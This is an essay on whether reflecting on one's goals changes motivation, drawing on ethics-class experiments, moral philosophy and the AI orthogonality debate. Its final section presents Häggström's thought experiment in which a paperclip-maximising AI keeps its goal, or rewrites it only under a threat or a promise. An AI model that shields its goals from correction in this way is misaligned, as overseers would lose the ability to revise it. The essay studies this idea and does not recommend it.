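# Does reflection on goals tend to change an agent's motivations? Evidence from intellectuals, ideology and religious conviction

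## What it takes for reflection to change a motivation

Reflection on goals means deliberately examining one's own aims and the reasons for having them. Someone who wonders whether her party still deserves her loyalty is reflecting on her goals, but someone who works out how the party can win the next election is not. Philosophers have long asked whether such reflection changes what people want and do, and psychologists have studied the question with tests, surveys and experiments. Writers on artificial intelligence have taken an interest more recently, because they disagree about whether a very capable machine would reconsider the aims its makers gave it.

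There are four common views of how reflection affects motivation. The first is that people who think well about their aims come to want better things. The second is that reasoning doesn't change people's aims, and cleverer people simply pursue the same aims by better means. The third is that people reason mainly to protect commitments they already hold. The fourth is that reflection may change people a good deal, but not in any one direction. It is hard to choose among these views because most of the evidence is about things related to reflection, such as intelligence or education, rather than reflection itself, and most of the recorded outcomes are only related to motivation.

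### Intelligence, analytic thinking, training and reflection

In the debate about machines, intelligence usually means skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, call this instrumental intelligence and distinguish it from human general intelligence, which they say includes the ability to reflect on the goals themselves. An ordinary intelligence test measures only instrumental intelligence, because the examiner sets the goal of answering correctly and does not score how well candidates judge whether that goal is worth pursuing.

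Analytic thinking is the disposition to check a first intuition before answering. Researchers often measure it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gave to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents, which makes the bat $1.05. The arithmetic is easy, but many people never do it. Those who answered ten cents guessed that 92 percent of other people would solve the puzzle, while those who had solved it guessed 62 percent. A third of Frederick's respondents solved none of the three puzzles, and 17 percent solved them all.

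Psychologists disagree about how much scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test depend on checking intuitions and how much on numerical ability. In *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, Sinayev and Peters (2015) counted avoiding the tempting wrong answer as reflection, even when people gave a different wrong answer, and counted then getting the sum right as calculation. Calculation explained the test's ability to predict sound decisions, and reflection added nothing. Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022) pooled many studies in *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*. They attributed 69 percent of the variation in scores to intelligence and numerical ability and found no sign of a separate reflection factor. In *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011) conjecture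 instead that the test measures a tendency to skimp on thinking that intelligence tests don't measure.

Studies in which people think aloud also suggest that puzzle scores are an imperfect measure of reflection. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, cite an earlier study of the numerical puzzles in which 77 percent of correct responses began with the correct answer, so there was no bad intuition to overcome, and 39 percent of the tempting wrong answers came with some second thoughts. In their own recordings, which used puzzles without numbers (you overtake the runner in second place; what place are you in now?), both rates were lower, between 19 and 31 percent.

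The dispute over arithmetic matters less for the question about motives, because a person who catches the mistake in the bat-and-ball problem has only checked an answer. Her score is at best indirect evidence that she ever examines her aims.

Philosophical training comes closer, since ethics courses discuss aims, but the largest study of philosophy students measures habits and skills of thought. Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, analysed the records of 649,511 American undergraduates, 4,843 of them philosophy majors. After adjusting for students' freshman baselines, they found that philosophy majors outscored all other majors on tests of verbal and logical reasoning, and on self-reported habits such as curiosity and intellectual rigour. In Dartmouth's *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers* (2025), a summary for general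 readers, they acknowledge that their measures do not show whether graduates use these abilities for truth and justice or for personal gain.

### Ends, means and moral verdicts

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, distinguishes final goals from instrumental ones. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a step towards a final goal. People often revise their instrumental goals when they find a better way to achieve the same final goal, so the dispute is about whether reflection changes final goals.

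Reflection can change what a person does without changing her final goals. A student who eats a burger most days because she likes the taste might give them up after a doctor persuades her that they are bad for her heart. Her final goals haven't changed, because she already wanted to stay healthy. If an argument about animal suffering persuades her instead, the case is harder to classify. The argument may give her a concern for farm animals that she never had. Or she may have always disliked causing needless pain and only now learned that eating burgers contributes to it, in which case she has found a new means to an old end. Her purchases would be the same either way, so one would have to know what she cared about beforehand to tell the two cases apart.

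Frederick faced a version of this problem when he compared people who solved all three of his puzzles with people who solved none. The high scorers were more willing to wait for $3,800 next month instead of taking $3,400 this month (60 percent against 35). A little calculation favours waiting, since taking the money now implies an annual discount rate of 280 percent. The groups did not reliably differ on two questions he meant as measures of sheer impatience, about waiting for a longer massage and putting off a tooth extraction. But low scorers also offered about twice as much to have a book shipped overnight, so the pattern is not consistent. Frederick leaves open whether reflection affects the underlying preference or only the reasoning about how to satisfy it.

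A person's moral judgement can also change without her motivation changing, and vice versa. A moral judgement is a verdict that something is right or wrong, while motivation is what moves a person to act, whatever she says or judges. The student may decide that the argument against eating meat is sound, report this sincerely in a survey, and still order the burger. Perhaps a sincere verdict always brings some motivation with it, but it plainly need not bring enough to change what she eats. She may also stop buying burgers because her friends have stopped, without changing her verdict.

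### Four steps, with a meat-eater as the example

Müller and Cannon argue that a generally intelligent agent could reconsider its goals, and they list four objections an opponent might raise. Each objection denies a different step in the process. In a person's case, she must be able to reflect on her aims, actually do so, revise an aim as a result, and then act on the revision.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, collected data on most of this sequence from 1,332 students in introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Some discussion groups read an article by James Rachels arguing that modern meat production causes great suffering and that enjoying the taste is not a good enough reason to allow it. The other groups read an article by Singer on giving to charity. Each group debated its article for fifty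 minutes. The researchers sent the students an anonymous questionnaire about a week later, and they also obtained dining-card receipts from before and after the debates.

Rachels wrote for beginners, and a student who can follow his argument can almost certainly apply it to her own eating. But she can also spend fifty minutes examining his premises for a grade without asking what she herself should eat. The researchers excluded students who missed the discussion, and a third of the meat-ethics respondents reported watching an optional advocacy film to the end, though neither fact shows which students examined their own aims.

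The questionnaire gives imperfect evidence that students revised their views. Among students who had discussed meat, 43 percent agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of those who had discussed charity. The groups differed less on whether they planned to choose other food when they could, at 42 percent and 37 percent. Before the debates, 52 percent of each group's larger purchases (those of $4.99 or more) contained meat. Afterwards, this fell to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group.

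The data only weakly support the explanation that the argument changed students' moral opinions and those opinions then changed what they ate. Students' agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical correlated at −.13 with the share of their later purchases that contained meat, so opinion accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation. Their stated plan to avoid such meat correlated at only −.22. Schwitzgebel and colleagues therefore leave other explanations open. Some students may have come to like ham a little less, and so bought less of it, without changing any belief. Every teaching assistant who taught the meat material was a vegetarian, so students may have followed their example more than the argument.

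Whether an agent can revise a goal without acting on it also depends on how "goal" is defined. Häggström, writing about machines, dismisses this possibility because he defines an AI system's goal as whatever the system acts towards. If human goals were defined the same way, the student who condemns meat but eats it would never have revised her goal. For people, it is more useful to treat revising a goal and acting on it as separate steps, because people sincerely profess aims that they don't act on, and how far their conduct departs from those aims is part of what is in dispute.

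### What "tends to" demands

Müller and Cannon rest their case on the fact that humans sometimes reflect on goals, revise them and act accordingly. One example is enough to show that this sometimes happens. The primatologist Jane Goodall says that she became a vegetarian after reading Singer's book *Animal Liberation*. If her account is right, a philosophical argument can change what a person eats, but one case doesn't show how often this happens. People tell Goodall's story because she converted, while readers who admired the book and went on eating meat had no story to tell. Claims on the other side can be just as modest. The orthogonality thesis is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, and it could be true even if clever people had a strong tendency to want good things.

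To establish a tendency, researchers need a comparison group. In earlier work, Prinzing and Vazquez found that students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already scored far above the population average on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Researchers who tested such students only at graduation might have credited philosophy with an ability the students already had. Random assignment solves this problem in large samples by making the groups similar at the start. Where it is impractical, researchers can measure people beforehand and adjust for the differences. Schwitzgebel and colleagues used both approaches to some extent. Spring registration assigned many students almost at random, the autumn courses were more haphazard, and the receipts provided a baseline. Meat buying stayed at 52 percent in the charity group, and without that comparison, the fall in the other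 group could have been an effect of the time of year.

A tendency also has a direction, and arguments do not always change people in the direction their authors intend. Singer's article condemns spending on luxuries, yet the students who read it agreed less than the others that they planned to avoid such spending. If an argument moves half its readers one way and half equally far the other way, the average stays the same, and a researcher who looks only at averages will wrongly conclude that nobody changed. A claim that reflection improves people also needs a standard of improvement that does not depend on the result. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose to study meat partly because philosophers who write on the subject largely agree that eating less factory-farmed meat is morally better. This let the researchers state in advance which way good reflection should change people.

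The change also has to last, since a resolution that lapses within days is hardly a new motive. In the Riverside receipts, meat made up 47 percent of the meat group's larger purchases in the first two weeks and 45 percent over the whole period afterwards. The effect shows no sign of fading in these figures, but the records stop in December, and the researchers claim only that it lasts for at least several weeks. *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (2023), a randomised trial, covers a much longer period. Students who received information about meat and the climate cut their meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points, with no reversal over three years. However, these students learned about consequences, so the lasting change may have been a better choice of means to goals they already had.

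One good result does not establish a general rule. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also sent their students $10 restaurant vouchers, and these showed no effect: 18 of 185 students in the meat group and 18 of 188 in the charity group bought a meatless item. Too few students redeemed the vouchers for this to be strong evidence against the result from the receipts. The same team extended the work with 730 more students in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. The wider literature on persuading people to eat less meat is contested. A recent meta-analysis is titled *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, but Reinstein, Capitán and Jan (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report two evaluations that were critical of it on the whole.

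### What each kind of evidence can measure

Evidence on the larger question comes mostly from life stories, surveys, records of conduct and experiments, and these bear on different steps.

| Kind of evidence | Steps on which it bears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | All four, in a single life | How many others reflected as hard and stayed as they were |
| Correlations between ability or education and values | Ability, and the values that people report | Whether anyone examined those values, and which came first |
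| Observed conduct | Action | What reflection or revision, if any, lay behind it |
| Experiments | Revision, and action where researchers track it | Whether participants examined their own aims, and often how long the change lasts |

Leaving a party or a church can take decades, and only a biography is likely to follow someone for that long. But for the two middle steps, a biographer depends heavily on the subject's own account. Letters and diaries from the time are better evidence for these steps than a memoir, because the author of a memoir gives the reasons she finds convincing when she writes it.

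Correlational studies cover far more people, but their results are far easier to misread. In Prinzing and Vazquez's data, students who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, had 57 percent greater odds of choosing philosophy. If philosophy graduates held some value more often than other people, the reason might be that different people choose philosophy, rather than that studying it changed them.

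Records of what people did are less distorted than questionnaires by the wish to look good, but they don't show why people acted. Experiments come closest to showing that a prompt to reflect caused a change, but researchers control only the prompt and can't be sure that participants reflected. They could use Byrd and colleagues' method and record people thinking aloud as they weigh an argument about their own lives, which would at least show who had applied the argument to themselves.

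## The view that reflection corrects what people want

People sometimes want things because of a mistake, a habit picked up in childhood, or a failure to consider anyone's interests but their own. Philosophers who think reflection corrects motives expect careful thought to expose these flaws and weaken the wants that depend on them, but they disagree about what produces the correction. Some predict what real people will come to want, while others describe only what an ideally rational person would want, which studies of behaviour can test only indirectly.

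### Reasoning beyond one's own interests

Peter Singer offered a historical version of the view in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), where he compared reasoning to an escalator that may carry a person further than she meant to go. He illustrated this with a story about Thomas Hobbes, who is said to have opened Euclid at the theorem of Pythagoras, declared it impossible, and then followed the proof back through the earlier propositions until he had to accept it.

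Singer thinks ethics can work the same way. Early humans already cared about their relatives and about partners who returned favours. But people who must defend their conduct to the rest of a group have to offer reasons that others could share, because a benefit to themselves gives nobody else a reason to accept what they did. Someone used to giving such reasons can then ask why they should apply only to her tribe, or only to her species.

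Singer's argument that reasoning widens moral concern applies only to people who care about being consistent. A slaveholder who notices that he denies his slaves what he demands for himself can free them, but he can also persuade himself that they are a lesser kind of human being. Singer recognizes that self-interest and family loyalty work against impartial reasoning, so his claim is best read as describing a steady pressure over generations. Such a gradual effect is hard to test because trade, law and war also changed whose interests people took into account.

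In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that human beings, unlike other animals, can notice a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. On her account, a desire gives people a reason only if they can endorse it on reflection. They decide by drawing on a practical identity, her term for a description under which they value themselves, such as mother, citizen or doctor. For example, a doctor who wants to go home while a patient is waiting cannot endorse that desire and still think of herself as the doctor she wants to be.

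People can give up most of these identities, but Korsgaard argues that they cannot give up their identity as human beings, because needing reasons is part of being human. She concludes that anyone who treats anything as a reason already values her own humanity and cannot consistently deny the same value to other people's. In a reply printed in the same book, G. A. Cohen asked about a Mafioso who reflects on his life and endorses a code of honour that requires him to kill. Korsgaard concedes that the code binds him in a sense, but she thinks that if he kept asking why his honour mattered, he would find himself committed to valuing humanity in general, and so to leaving the Mafia. Even if she is right, an actual Mafioso may stop asking long before he reaches that conclusion.

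### Smith on desires that no argument could fault

Michael Smith gives the most ambitious version of this view in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. He asks what people would want for its own sake if their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, collects the conditions such a person must meet. She must have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, imagine her options properly, and make no mistakes about means. She must also be free of depression and apathy, and care whether her desires are coherent and justified. Smith claimed that everyone who met these conditions would want the same things. The claim covered every possible agent, because a desire that all living people happened to share might still be an accident. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, restates the argument and partly withdraws it.

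Differences in taste, such as preferring beer or wine, seem to contradict Smith's claim that fully rational agents would want the same things. Smith answered that a taste is part of a person's circumstances. He prefers beer, but he can agree that if he preferred wine he would have a reason to visit a bar that serves good wine. He and a wine drinker can therefore want the same thing for anyone with a given taste. Sobel uses an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that ideals work differently. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is content to eat it if he ever comes to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. For Smith's claim to hold, fully rational agents would therefore have to agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes and also share their ideals.

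Smith needed a process that would make people's desires converge, and he found it in the link between desires and beliefs about what is desirable. If a coherent person becomes convinced that something is worth wanting, she comes to want it, so an argument that changes her belief should also change her desire. He thought history gave some grounds for optimism, because moral argument tends to produce agreement and had helped end some disputes that once seemed permanent. He expected more progress as religious thinking lost influence and people became better at critical thinking.

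Smith now calls his attempt to establish convergence a failure, and other philosophers doubt convergence for different reasons. Even without convergence, a person's desires could still follow her own beliefs about what is worth wanting. How closely this happens in ordinary people is a separate question. Among the Riverside students, opinions about factory farming poorly predicted how much meat they bought. Smith could reply, surely correctly, that the students were not fully coherent, but then his theory doesn't predict how much arguments will move people like them.

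Smith has replaced his old argument with one that starts from what it is to be an agent. Agents form beliefs about means and act to satisfy their desires. Ranking them by how well they do this requires no moral assumptions, much as ranking parasites by how well they live off their hosts requires none. He believes that all reflective agents turn out to have the same moral obligations. This claim again describes a standard, which an agent may fall far short of.

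### Brandt on desires that fade when people face the facts

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) contains something closer to a psychological prediction. Brandt noticed that many therapies change what patients do partly by confronting them with facts. As Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains, he kept only this element and called the result "cognitive psychotherapy", although no therapist offers it in that pure form. It goes as follows:

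1. Take something that a person wants for its own sake. She would go on wanting it even if she put all thought of its consequences out of her mind.
2. Gather the information that could affect this particular desire. In the summary by Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, she may draw on the science of her day, publicly accessible evidence and the principles of logic.
3. Have her picture this information as vividly as possible, again and again, at a suitable time.
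4. Keep out every other influence, including an adviser's prestige, words that praise or condemn, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced moods such as relaxation.
5. See what she still wants. A desire that would not survive the process is irrational. A desire that would survive it, or that the process would create, is rational.

The repetition matters because people often know the relevant facts already. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a book chapter critical of the theory, gives the example of a twenty-year-old with an overwhelming desire to start smoking. She knows that at sixty she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but sixty is too far off for her to worry about. The chapter treats her desire as one that facts and logic might extinguish. If the desire faded after she pictured that fear often enough, Brandt would call it irrational, even though she had learned nothing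 new.

Brandt's explanation relies on conditioning. Children learn to like or dislike a thing because they once experienced it with something pleasant or painful, and they extend the feeling to whatever resembles it. A man bitten by a dog at age four may dislike all dogs. Hearing that most dogs are harmless is unlikely to change this, but repeatedly thinking about how they differ from the one that bit him might.

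Brandt accepts that some other desires should survive, because people learn them so firmly in early life that no amount of exposure to the facts will remove them. By his definition, these desires are rational. Sennett applies this to a man who eats compulsively although he fully understands the danger to himself. If the facts leave his craving intact, the craving counts as rational, which Sennett thinks is absurd. He suggests that desires that facts don't affect might be neither rational nor irrational. Whichever label is right, Brandt allows that some of a person's strongest desires may stay the same no matter which facts she considers.

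Velleman objects that the same facts can be presented vividly in different ways, and that the difference may affect what a person ends up wanting. The would-be smoker could look at a photograph of a diseased lung, study a table of death rates, or listen to an old man describe sixty years of enjoyable cigarettes. All three could be accurate, so the facts don't settle which to use. This objection counts against the prediction as well as the definition, because if photographs put people off smoking in an experiment, the cause might be the use of photographs rather than the facts they show.

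According to a wider family of theories, what is good for a person is whatever she would want if she were fully informed. Loeb (1995) gives another example from the philosopher Peter Railton, for whom a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he had full and vivid information about himself and his situation and made no errors of reasoning. In his best-known objection, made in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, David Sobel (1994) argues that this approach is unworkable.

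Sobel objects that a fully informed person would need to know what each possible life is like for the one who lives it. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, outlines the two ways Sobel considers for her to learn this firsthand. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but a villager who has never left home has a different life from someone who lives in the same village and remembers ten cities. Or she could forget each life before starting the next. She would then judge different lives at different times with different knowledge, and it is unclear how to combine her verdicts if they conflict. Murphy (1999) quotes the underlying worry that people value things as they do partly because of the limitations that the theory removes.

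Gwern replies that the objection assumes an infallible judge, and that a fallible one could manage with less than complete knowledge. This may not be enough to defend full information as a definition of what is good for someone. The objection is weaker against Brandt's prediction, because people can find out whether picturing lung cancer weakens a desire to smoke without knowing what every possible life is like.

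Brandt's procedure also may not be reflection. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that he confuses conditioning with deliberation, and that he separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones when he meant to separate rational from irrational ones. A person could look at the same pictures every day without ever asking what she ought to want, and her desire might still fade. Brandt can accept this, since he requires only that facts and logic change the desire. It is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks that people improve their desires by examining them.

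### Müller and Cannon's argument from general intelligence

Müller and Cannon extend the case from people to any agent with general intelligence, including a machine. Their target is the warning that a superintelligent machine might pursue a goal that is disastrous for humanity. The part of their argument that concerns reflection has five steps:

1. The people who give this warning imagine an intellect like the human one, only much greater. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains.
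2. Human intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals and to revise them, sometimes on ethical grounds.
3. An intellect that far exceeded the human one would therefore have this ability too.
4. An opponent would have to deny one of the four steps that lead from being able to reflect to acting on a revised goal, but humans sometimes take them all.
5. So the claim that this kind of intelligence can go with any goal needs substantial new arguments.

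Müller and Cannon support the claim about humans with examples. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. She may also stop playing because something more important needs her attention. They add that someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could question that goal and revise it.

The chess player probably hasn't changed any final goal. She cared more about the child than about winning before she sat down, and she only had to remember it. The sand-counter has no other goal to appeal to, so he would be a much better example, but he is imaginary. Real people have many aims, and when they revise one, it is often because it conflicts with another. We can therefore learn little from their revisions about what an agent with a single aim would do.

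Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program. The usual warnings assume that it could work out that bribing its opponent, or killing all humans, would help it to win. If it can think about things outside the game, they ask why it could not also consider that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find any line between the two kinds of thought arbitrary. Häggström, who defends the orthogonality thesis, has replied to them. Even if Müller and Cannon are right, an agent that can ask whether its goal is worth pursuing may decide that it is. They also say that a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction was ethically best, though they don't advocate that view.

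Peter Railton has suggested a reason to expect moral competence as well as the ability to reflect. According to Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Railton argued in 2020 that people's responsiveness to evidence and to moral considerations may develop from a common root, so that learning of either kind depends on the other. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. A child who finds out why her playmate is crying learns about both other minds and harm, and it would be hard to teach her one without the other. If Railton is right, highly intelligent systems would normally develop moral abilities too, and removing those abilities would damage the rest of their intelligence. He doesn't claim that an intelligent agent without moral abilities is impossible.

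An agent can be responsive to a moral consideration, in the sense of noticing it and taking it into account, without caring about it. A successful con man must notice that his victim is lonely and trusting and understand that she will be hurt, but he doesn't have to mind. Dung similarly argues that a machine might give the best available answers to moral questions, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring about what it ought to do. He allows, though, that intelligence and final goals might be independent in machines but not in humans. Railton's claim could therefore still be true of human development, if learning to notice harm usually also teaches people to care about it.

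### Whether knowing what is right would be enough

Another argument tries to close the gap between understanding morality and caring about it. Dung attributes it to Häggström, and it combines three claims from moral philosophy:

1. Moral realism: some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks about them.
2. Knowable moral truth: it is possible to find out which claims these are, so a very intelligent agent would know them.
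3. Moral internalism, in its strong form: anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it.

It seems to follow that a very intelligent agent would be motivated to act morally. Each premise has respectable support. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65 percent of the specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. They were more evenly divided on internalism, with 41 percent favouring it and 45 percent favouring externalism, the view that a person can sincerely make a moral judgement without being motivated by it. The survey figures don't show how many accept all three premises, and Dung thinks that moral realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

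Many internalists hold a weaker view, that a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh that motivation. A very intelligent agent might not be normal or rational in the required sense, or it might be somewhat motivated to do right but much more strongly motivated to do something else.

Dung's main reply grants the strong form of internalism. He considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well and don't care about it, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and feels no inclination to follow it. A strong internalist usually accepts that such a professor could exist, but denies that she sincerely judges that she ought to keep her promises when she says she ought to. She may only mean that other people would call it her duty, or she may never have really grasped the concept. On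 Dung's reading, internalism is a claim about which states of mind count as moral judgements, and it does not predict how a clever person who talks fluently about right and wrong will behave. A machine that declared killing wrong and then killed everyone would therefore not be a counterexample to internalism.

The same applies to people. If a student condemns factory farming in a questionnaire and then buys a burger without any reluctance, a strong internalist can say that her condemnation was not sincere. Because the theory allows this reply, purchase records can't refute it, and it gives no grounds for predicting what students will buy.

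A rationalist, who thinks that reason itself requires people to be moral, could answer that Dung has overlooked the second premise. If the professor makes no genuine moral judgements, then she doesn't know that she ought to keep her promises, and a very intelligent agent was supposed to know such truths. Dung responds that she lacks the right motivation, and that this has nothing to do with her intelligence. The rationalist can insist that being moved by a moral truth is part of understanding it, but then he can no longer assume that intelligence is enough to understand it.

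In *Moral requirements are still not rational requirements*, Noordhof (1999) describes and rejects a different answer, suggested by Smith's work. On this view, moral requirements apply to rational agents as such, and we expect people to do what morality requires, so being rational must be enough to justify that expectation. If so, the unmoved professor is failing to be rational, however well she argues.

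The word "expect" is ambiguous here. A teacher may expect her pupils to hand in their homework, in the sense that she holds them to it, while also expecting that half of them won't. Smith's truism is plausible as a claim about what we may demand of people, but much less so as a forecast. Even if Smith is right and the professor is irrational, she may still be brilliant in Dung's sense, since he treats intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. To answer Dung, a rationalist would also have to show that people who become better at reasoning in general become more rational in Smith's demanding sense, and no analysis of the word "ought" can establish that.

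## The view that reason serves goals it does not choose

David Hume argued in "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that reasoning alone cannot produce a motive. If he was right, people who reason better will learn more about the world and choose better means to their goals, but that is no reason to expect them to want better things. Some writers on artificial intelligence go further and argue that a clever agent would usually have a reason to keep whatever goal it already has.

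### Hume on reason and desire

Hume describes two kinds of reasoning. One works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and the other works out causes and effects from experience. He thinks neither kind can motivate a person who doesn't already care about the outcome. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes, and the total wouldn't move him to act if he didn't care about paying. Reasoning shows people how to get what attracts them and avoid what repels them, but it doesn't produce the attraction or repulsion.

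Hume concludes that reason cannot resist a desire either, because only an opposing impulse can hold an impulse back, and reason cannot produce one. He argues separately that reason cannot contradict a passion such as anger because anger, like thirst, does not represent the world as being a certain way, and so cannot be false as a belief can. A passion may rest on a false belief, or lead someone to choose means that won't work, but even then the mistake lies in the belief. If a man makes no such mistake, it is not contrary to reason for him to prefer even the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger.

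Hume called reason the "slave of the passions", but he thought reflection could do more than that phrase suggests. He says that his longing for a fruit would stop as soon as someone convinced him that it tasted bad. By the same logic, a man who hates his brother for stealing an inheritance may stop hating him if he learns that a lawyer took the money. Hume can accept that this would be a large change in the man's motives. He denies only that reasoning could create a new want without drawing on an old one.

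When people feel that reason has overcome a desire, as they often do, Hume thinks they are mistaking a calm passion for reason, such as kindness to children, benevolence or the love of life. A mother who wants to shout at her son but makes herself speak gently may credit reason, when by Hume's account a calm passion restrained her. These passions cause so little disturbance that people know them mainly by their effects. In a later work, Hume repeats that what people usually call reason is a general and calm passion that takes a distant view.

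This account of the mother is believable, but it makes Hume's theory hard to test. Whenever reflection seems to have given someone a new motive, Hume's followers can say that a calm passion was there all along. The mother can't prove them wrong by looking inward, because she would barely have felt such a passion. The only way to tell is to find out what she cared about before she reflected, which was also the difficulty with the student who gave up burgers.

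### Williams on where deliberation starts

Bernard Williams develops Hume's idea in *Internal and external reasons*. He uses "subjective motivational set" for everything that can move a person, including her desires, loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects. On his account, she has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some part of this set and the connection doesn't depend on a false belief. For example, a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't.

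Williams thinks deliberation can do more than find means to an end. It can help a person fit two aims into the same week, decide which of them matters more to her, or settle what would count as an entertaining evening. Imagination can also create or remove desires. Someone who has always wanted to retire to a remote island may lose the wish once she pictures a whole winter there.

Williams holds that deliberation has to start from something the person already cares about. His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. The men in Owen's family have all been soldiers, and the family insists that he has a reason to join the army, but he hates everything about military life. Williams argues that their claim is true only if correct deliberation would lead Owen to want to enlist, whatever he had wanted before. He sees no way for this to happen, because Owen has no motive from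 which such deliberation could begin. Owen's family might still wear him down until he enlisted, but that would not show that he had reasoned his way to it.

If Williams is right, two people can reflect equally well and end up with different aims because they began with different ones. His view gives no support to Smith's hope that ideal reasoning would lead everyone to the same desires, but it does allow that reflection can change people substantially. Owen is unusual in having no motive to join the army, but a slaveholder who loves his own children has a motive he can reason from when he sees a slave's child sold.

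### The orthogonality thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, extends the separation of reason and motive to all possible minds. He argues that skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning could serve any goal, even counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and he doesn't rely on Hume's theory to defend it, though that theory would support it. Even if some beliefs about what is good motivate people on their own, a very intelligent agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might never form those beliefs.

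Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This may make him irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning, and the thesis is only about that kind of ability.

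In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be less intelligent, or wants to impress people who would like it to be less intelligent, will not stay intelligent for long. An agent also cannot function if its goal is too complicated to use, for instance if it needs twenty years to check what the goal is. He therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

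Armstrong argues that anyone who denies this must name a goal that no efficient agent could ever have. They must then believe that a human society with huge resources, a million years and every incentive would fail to build an efficient agent with that goal. They must also believe that the society could not achieve the goal by its own efforts, however much it wanted to, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about people. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article, makes a similar point. If an alien offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many.

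The example shows that intelligence can serve a silly goal, but the people in it want the money. They would stop making paperclips as soon as the alien stopped paying, so paperclips are only an instrumental goal for them. The example doesn't show whether human psychology would allow a person to come to want paperclips for their own sake, and still want them after thinking it over.

### Why an agent might keep its goal

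Häggström imagines a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Something prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. He argues that it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, the only standard it has is the number of paperclips.

Suppose the machine expects 100 million paperclips and 10 surviving wetlands if it keeps its goal, and 2 million paperclips and 900 wetlands if it changes goals. It may predict both wetland figures perfectly and understand why people value wetlands. But it judges the two outcomes by its present goal, so it compares only the paperclip figures and keeps that goal. A machine that already wanted to preserve ecosystems would compare the wetland figures and choose the second outcome.

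The same standard can also favour a change. In Häggström's example, a more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems reads the paperclip maximiser's code and gives it an ultimatum. If it refuses to change its goal, the other machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it agrees, the other machine will build and look after a heap of paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, a Swedish mountain. The maximiser works out which choice leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal. Either half of the ultimatum could be enough:

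| What the other machine does | Paperclips if the maximiser keeps its goal | Paperclips if it changes its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 million | 2 million |
| Threatens to destroy it and all paperclips unless it changes | 0 | 2 million |
| Promises a stock of 500 million paperclips if it changes | 100 million | 500 million |

The promise doesn't have to be certain. If the maximiser thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other machine will keep its word, and expects 2 million paperclips if it doesn't, changing its goal gives it an expected 101.6 million, slightly more than keeping it. Threats are more disputed. Häggström notes that his example seems to fail for an agent that follows functional decision theory, a controversial account of rational choice that its proponents designed partly to protect agents against blackmail.

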